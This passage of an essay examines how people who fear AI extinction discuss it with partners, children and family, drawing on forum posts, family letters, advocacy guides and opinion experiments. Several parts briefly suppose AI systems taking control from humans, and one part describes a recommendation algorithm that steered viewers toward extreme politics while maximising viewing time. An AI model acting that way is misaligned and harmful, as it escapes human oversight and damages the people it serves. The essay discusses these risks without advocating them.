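The coach admits to a professional interest in people taking this seriously, and to hearing mainly from people who had already decided to talk to someone. Another reason to doubt the diagnosis is that the writer on AI risk got sympathy from his friends at once, without a long explanation, and disliked it because they didn't believe him. More background might not have helped, since a friend can understand timelines and still think them wrong. People also comfort a colleague after a frightening medical appointment without knowing much about the disease, so an hour of theory can't always be necessary. Background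 probably matters more when the worry is about a specific event, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, whose importance isn't obvious to an outsider.

### Children

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Wise recalls that the children learned about extinction through dinosaurs. One of them became interested in whether humans could die out too, and used to check the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI risk, and a bit more about biological risks, but the children couldn't really grasp anything worse than the pandemic they had just lived through. They worried more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat, because they had heard more about those from people outside the family. Wise wrote this in 2024, well before AI extinction was widely covered in the news, and a child today could easily hear about it from people outside the family too.

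Wise also asked the older children whether it is fair to have a child whose life may be cut short, which troubles some would-be parents. They said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. It is encouraging that the question evidently didn't crush them. But children who can't picture anything worse than a pandemic may not have understood the question, and few would tell their parents that they would rather not have been born.

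Wise's worry has changed family life mostly in ways that don't require telling the children about it. They go to ordinary school, partly because, judging from the pandemic, they wouldn't be happier out of it. Wise also doesn't want to be a "crackpot" who leaves them unprepared for a fairly normal future. The family hugs more, has more fun and travels more, even when a trip means missing lessons. A parent who is unsure can do all of this without telling a child anything frightening that they would have to take back if the fear turned out to be wrong.

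Wise's post doesn't settle what to do when the parent is much more pessimistic. The person who featured it on LessWrong had a three-month-old daughter and asked how to protect a child's psychological wellbeing while being honest that extinction soon seems likely. They hadn't expected to feel so weighed down by wanting a good world for her and feeling unable to provide it.

The commenters offered little experience of their own. One, who was writing a book for a six-year-old son, would act around children as if the world were already a utopia but still tell them about the dangers ahead, because children love scary fairy tales. Children usually enjoy those tales knowing they aren't true, so a parent who believes the danger is real would be relying on the child to mistake it for fiction.

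Another commenter thought parents should prepare their children to have only one child themselves, in case the future economy can't support more. Someone objected that this rested on a lot of assumptions, and the commenter partly retreated to encouraging children to be flexible about their plans. The retreat makes sense because a child who hears the original advice at six may hold on to it for decades after the parent has changed their mind.

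Two parents had a more reassuring exchange under the EA Forum post about the writer's son. One, a man who lectures on global catastrophes, commented that he thinks about such risks every day and has a two-year-old son. The boy started life in intensive care, with worse odds of survival than his father now gives the world, and is happy and healthy. His father thinks he will more likely than not reach old age. Another reader found the comment "validating and clarifying". The comment would be less useful to a parent whose p(doom) is 80%.

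### Hearing it from strangers

Many people first hear about AI doom on their phones, and Coxon's warning in September 2026 spread on social media. Hubinger backed him and, according to Axios, said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Many people treated his statement as a public relations disaster or as marketing before the company sold shares to the public.

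Molly Kinder took the warnings at face value. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), written for CNN, reports that she read them on social media while walking home from her children's elementary school in Washington, DC, and stopped a block from where she had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye. Kinder, a mother of three, had been a researcher at Brookings, a think tank, and left to start an organisation concerned with AI's impact on jobs. She already knew a good deal about how AI could disrupt society, but that didn't help. "I immediately reacted to it as a mother," she said, and she cleared her schedule.

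Kinder's reaction suggests that someone can know about AI and still be unprepared for this particular news. She was already familiar with the subject, so by the coach's account she should have been easy to talk to. A husband could be badly mistaken if he assumes that his wife will take his estimate calmly because she works in technology.

For others, the news builds up slowly. *Raised By a Doomer* (2026), a reader's piece in the US politics newsletter Tangle, describes looking at a phone on a beautiful autumn day in London and feeling a familiar tightness in the throat. Warnings about powerful AI had filled the writer's social media feed for six months. Some seemed better justified than others, but enough of the arguments were strong to hold the writer's attention. The writer accepted the fear as part of staying informed about what might be a matter of life and death for humanity.

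Someone this worried about AI already knows about the risk, so another warning over lunch would add to their worry. A relative who asks how the last few months have been might instead hear about symptoms like a tight throat. A person who keeps quiet to protect someone like this may be trying to prevent a fear that is already there.

### Whose side of the story

Nearly all the accounts of conversations between people who know each other come from the person who was already worried. The anonymous poster reports the girlfriend's arguments and calls them shallow, the coach passes on what clients said about their friends, and only a parent describes what Wise's children said. Any of these listeners might remember the conversation differently. Kinder and the London writer gave their own accounts as listeners, but strangers had alarmed them.

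Counting forum posts can't show how often these conversations go badly, because people choose which ones to write about. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people tell a partner about their estimate, and 900 of the talks go reasonably well while 100 go badly. If one in a hundred of the good talks leads to a post, and one in ten of the bad ones does, readers will find 9 good stories and 10 bad ones, even though only a tenth of the talks went badly. The bias could also run the other way, because a person whose marriage broke up over AI may not want to discuss it in public.

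The stories are better evidence of what can happen. A clever partner may be unmoved, another may become so anxious that the couple stops discussing the subject, and a friend's sympathy may feel like an insult. One honest account is enough to show that a reaction is possible, so the suspicion that the first couple's story is a parody matters a great deal.

Some listeners' accounts are missing because nobody wanted to hear them. When the writer on AI risk asked LessWrong readers whether his trouble with friends sounded familiar, he preferred to hear only from people who already accepted the risk as real. He thought comments from anyone else, however kind, would probably cause more of the friction he was writing about. His request excluded the friends who had tried to comfort him.

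## Advice on wording, and what research says about it

A computer science student described on the EA Forum how a conversation with their mother went from a PhD to human extinction in a few lines. When she asked why they wanted the degree, the student said they wanted to help people, maybe by reducing existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's prospects. "Whoa, existential risks?" she said. The student backtracked, saying that maybe it wouldn't be that bad and that AI with good goals could solve many of the world's problems. She asked what would happen if the goals weren't good. The student guessed that AIs could kill off humanity. She said "Whoa!" again, and they changed the subject.

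The mother asked all the questions, so the student volunteered very little. She was asking about her child's career but heard about the end of the world, and not how it might happen, how likely it was or what a PhD could do about it. The student asked the forum for less sensational articles and videos, and for ways to discuss such work without seeming to have joined a "Doomsday cult".

### Softer descriptions, comparisons and famous names

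One respondent guessed that a direct explanation excites about 20% of people and frightens the other 80%, and recommended telling family that the work is about "safe and fair AI". That description is true and would be enough for small talk with a cousin, but it leaves out the student's main reason for doing the PhD. The student's mother has already heard that reason, so suddenly switching to fairness would look like an attempt to hide it.

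Another reply suggested starting from nuclear weapons, a danger of similar size that everyone already recognizes. The comparison makes the worry sound less eccentric, but it hides an important difference. A nuclear war starts when people decide to fire, whereas the fear about AI is that people lose the power to decide. The comparison may also annoy some listeners. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to a public statement that put AI extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers thought such comparisons might cause a backlash, but their data didn't show whether they do.

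A third commenter suggested using YouTube's recommendation algorithm as an example. According to the commenter, Google trained the system to maximise viewing time, and it learned to steer people towards extreme politics because angry viewers were easier to keep. The example shows that a system can do damage without malice or robots, by pursuing exactly the goal it was given. But the commenter added that the problem has since been fixed. A mother could reasonably conclude that engineers will fix the next one too, whereas people with a high p(doom) fear a mistake that nobody will have the chance to fix.

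The same commenter, who worries about looking weird to their own parents, advised citing Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook. Citing him quickly counters the suspicion that the worry comes from a cult, but it doesn't explain the danger. It also hides the disagreement among experts, which a relative will find with five minutes of searching. Russell's writing may not change minds either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts who were given short readings on safety rated an excerpt by Russell most favourably, but that the readings had no clear effect on their opinions.

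Perhaps the most useful reply for this student advised them to work out their own reasons first, well enough to convince a much more sceptical version of themselves. Its writer admitted that they couldn't explain these ideas to their own parents, partly because of a language barrier.

### Two letters to families

A letter gives the writer time to work on the wording. George Rosenfeld, who works on AI risk at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, wrote one to his family and friends around Passover in 2026. *A personal letter on transformative AI* begins with his job, so his readers learn straight away why he spends so much time on the subject. He then says that his views aren't mainstream and that he was sceptical himself for a long time, until AI kept advancing faster than his cautious predictions. Sceptical relatives can recognise their own position in this without feeling stupid.

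Rosenfeld also gives his readers something to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take human experts. That time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and perhaps every four months more recently. People tend to underestimate this kind of growth, so it would have helped to add that after two years the tasks are about 11 times longer if the time doubles every seven months, and 64 times longer if it doubles every four. He also admits that he doesn't yet find AI very useful in his own work, which a campaigner would probably have left out.

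The frightening part covers engineered pandemics, a few people seizing extreme power, and AI systems taking over. Rosenfeld guesses that humanity will more likely than not avoid the worst of these, and he spends a section on possible benefits such as cured diseases and less poverty. He says it has felt strange and lonely to hold these views without sharing them. He ends by suggesting actions such as reading more, contacting a political representative or changing career.

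The letter has some weaknesses as an example to follow. "More likely than not" fits a p(doom) of 5% and also one of 45%. That vagueness may be kind in a letter to many people, but a sister who is deciding whether to have a child would have to ask for a more precise estimate. The letter is also long and ends as an appeal to act. Rosenfeld encourages his readers to form their own views but never asks them to write back. Some of the numbers also went out of date quickly. He cited annual revenue of $9 billion for Anthropic, and by the time his employer published the letter about six weeks later, the figure had reportedly reached $45 billion.

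Rosenfeld's letter is carefully worded, but he doesn't report how his family responded, so it's unclear whether the wording worked. When he shared the letter on the EA Forum, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against his short timelines. Another wrote, "As someone who ruined Greek Easter recently, I strongly relate."

Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, had written to his wife and three children that January about a different worry. In *Jim VandeHei's note to his kids* (2026), he says he is certain that AI will upend their work and lives within months, and urges them to use several chatbots every day. He mentions misinformation, concentrated wealth and bad people doing awful things at scale, but not extinction. His letter is more personal than Rosenfeld's. He acknowledges that his family's opinions range from wonder to worry, and he tells each child which talents will still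 matter and how AI could help with them. His wife, one of the recipients, responded by suggesting that he publish it.

VandeHei can be this brisk because the problem he addresses has a practical response. A student who fears for their first job can learn to use the tools, but someone who fears extinction has no equivalent step to take.

### Gentle advice and blunt advice

Most published guides recommend starting gently. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* suggests beginning with shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, then speaking plainly, pointing to real incidents, and listening before explaining. It also advises telling the story of how one came to worry instead of reciting a script. *Talking to friends and the public*, from the campaign group ControlAI, also recommends listening but supplies scripts, with comparisons to bridges and aeroplanes and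 a collection of quotations from AI company chiefs. A guide on LessWrong takes the gentlest approach, advising readers to pay close attention to the other person's reactions and to say only what that person wants to learn at that moment.

This is good manners, but all three guides are meant to win people over. ControlAI recommends answering a sceptic with a "bridging technique", which means acknowledging the point and then moving to the core message. Politicians do this in interviews, and a partner would notice that their point hadn't been answered. The LessWrong author leaves little room for the other person to be right, assuming that a smart person who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone must be missing some facts and listening to find out which ones.

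The advice to offer hope can also conflict with honesty. The Center for AI Safety warns that listeners who hear no reason for hope will just feel hopeless, and suggests mentioning government testing of AI models and cooperation between countries. Someone who thinks those efforts are useless can't honestly use them to comfort a parent, but could mention a reason for hope they believe in, such as the real possibility that their estimate is too high.

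Plain language can also be misunderstood. The Center suggests replacing "alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control", and one LessWrong user was surprised how readily ordinary people agreed that "we could lose control over it". Another user doubted that they meant the same thing by it. This user argued that most people already feel AI is out of their control because companies, governments and employers run it, and that they wouldn't think of an AI taking over the world unless they were talking about films. A husband who says "I'm scared we'll lose control of AI" should therefore check what his wife thinks he means.

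Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks that people who worry about AI are too timid. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners pick up on shame. If a speaker treats the belief as embarrassing, they will too, and they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious, sensible concern. The student's "I guess" and "maybe it wouldn't be that bad" illustrate his point. Soares' own evidence comes from conversations with elected officials and national security professionals. At one dinner where the other guests mentioned only modest dangers, an elected official said he was worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out. Five of the seven national security professionals Soares approached also strongly praised his book, but they dealt with threats for a living, and most of the elected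 officials he asked declined to comment publicly.

One of his examples of courageous speech is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." At home, that sentence would frighten people more than it should, because few parents hearing it from their son would realize that even the most likely cause of death can have a probability well below 50%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has a 30% chance of dying because of AI, 20% from heart disease, 15% from cancer and less from anything else. AI is then her most likely cause of death, but she has a 70% chance of dying from something else.

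Readers of the post raised objections that matter even more in families. One argued that if you treat a belief as obvious to someone who doesn't find it obvious, they will wonder whether you think they are an idiot. This reader would state the concern plainly but signal which parts are likely to sound strange. Soares agreed that considering what the other person believes is usually kind, and said he didn't want anyone to feign certainty. Another reader noticed that Soares's good examples all used "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while his bad ones began with phrases like "we can all agree" that pressed the listener to agree.

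Soares also proposes testing whether the speaker has straightforwardly named the key issue, rather than whether they have caused as much concern as possible. This test suits a close relationship better than most of the guides' advice, because a speaker can pass it in two sentences whatever the listener concludes. A commenter on Rosenfeld's post took a very different view, writing that people should cry when they hear that AI video models are improving, a standard by which any conversation that left the listener calm would have failed.

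A husband with a p(doom) of 20% might say, "I think there's about a one in five chance that AI kills most people or permanently takes control from us in the next thirty years. Many experts think it's lower. I'm telling you because it's been weighing on me, and you don't have to agree." This gives the outcome, the time frame, the uncertainty and his reason for speaking. A campaigner would want to end with a request instead, but his wife can answer this version with "that sounds awful, but I don't believe it" without spoiling their evening.

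### What experiments have measured

No published study seems to have followed people who told relatives their p(doom), or recorded what it was like for the relatives. Existing experiments measure what strangers think, usually within minutes of reading or hearing about AI extinction.

In ten small surveys, the Existential Risk Observatory showed 500 Americans and Dutch people news articles and videos about the risk of AI causing human extinction. The participants' average estimate of the chance that this happens within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The surveys had no comparison group, and the researchers didn't check how long the change lasted. Awareness was also still low at the time, and participants had often barely heard of the idea. In the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026), 34% of American respondents listed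 AI among three likely causes of human extinction, up from 7% in December 2022.

A commenter on a summary of that experiment, who was working on a similar project, said they didn't want to measure success by how many people had "a new nightmare to stress them out". The summary's author replied that they hadn't heard of anyone becoming very stressed. This is weak reassurance because the participants were strangers recruited online. The author's own experience is more informative. Learning about the risk at a talk had sometimes caused them stress and negative feelings, but they had never regretted it. But they had gone on to work on the problem, which most relatives won't do.

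Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. They randomly assigned participants to read five news items about extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits, or to read nothing. On a five-point scale of how capable AI is of causing an existential catastrophe, the extinction items raised the average answer by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about as much as if one reader in four had moved up one point. A ten-point version of the question showed no reliable effect after correction for the number of tests. Participants worried more about present harms throughout, and reading about extinction didn't consistently reduce that worry. So a father who mentions extinction probably won't make his daughter worry less about her job prospects, but a few alarming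 facts probably won't change her mind much either.

An hour-long event with an advocate can shift estimates more, at least among newcomers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event where Soares gave a short talk and then answered counterarguments and questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped from 50% to 70%, but mostly because people chose from a few wide ranges. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, the average rose by 12 points, and 60% gave a higher estimate. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

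The event had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. Still, the newcomers' result is a warning to couples. Their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after an hour on a question that divides people who have studied it for years. A partner who knows little about AI might adopt the other's estimate, and the couple would then lose a second opinion. It would be wise for that partner to read someone who disagrees before the couple decides anything.

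Only one of these experiments provides much evidence about emotion. Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's project at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or no article. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers calling the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the comparison group. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful one. People who read either the fearful or the hopeful article were slightly more likely to say they would start a conversation about the risks in the next six months. Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and a commenter pointed out that with only one article per emotion, something else about the articles could explain the differences. She asked how people felt while reading, so the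 study can't show whether any distress lasted.

Research on political messages is easier to misapply at home. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of four messages about AI, to find out what would make them sign a petition or contact a politician. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about extinction did worst. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show that the extinction messages had no effect. The fieldwork also took place almost a year before Coxon's warning. A later summary of focus groups, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), recommends moving from current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, through the Hugging Face break-in to future catastrophe. That order could make an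 explanation easier to follow, but a wife who has asked "what's wrong?" should get an answer before she hears about current problems such as data centres.

### How often families talk, and a comparison with climate change

Surveys of family conversations about AI have mostly not asked about extinction. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), for example, found in *What parents say about their teen's AI use* that just over half of 1,458 American parents of teenagers have talked with their teen about chatbots, while roughly four in ten never have. Parents also underestimate chatbot use, with 51% saying their teenager uses chatbots and 64% of teenagers saying they do. These findings suggest that for many families a conversation about doom would also be the first conversation about AI.

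Climate change is a closer comparison because it is also a large, politically divisive danger that people find hard to bring up. The George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication (2023) reports that only 37% of Americans said they discuss global warming with family and friends. It also cites research in which nonjudgmental one-on-one conversations, with both people sharing personal stories, changed opinions on emotionally charged subjects for a long time. This supports the guides' advice to listen and suggests that a patient talk can achieve more than a headline. But a canvasser wants to change opinions for good and never has to see the other person again. In a family, persuading someone can also harm the relationship. If a son convinces his mother that AI will probably kill her, she may stop enjoying his visits.
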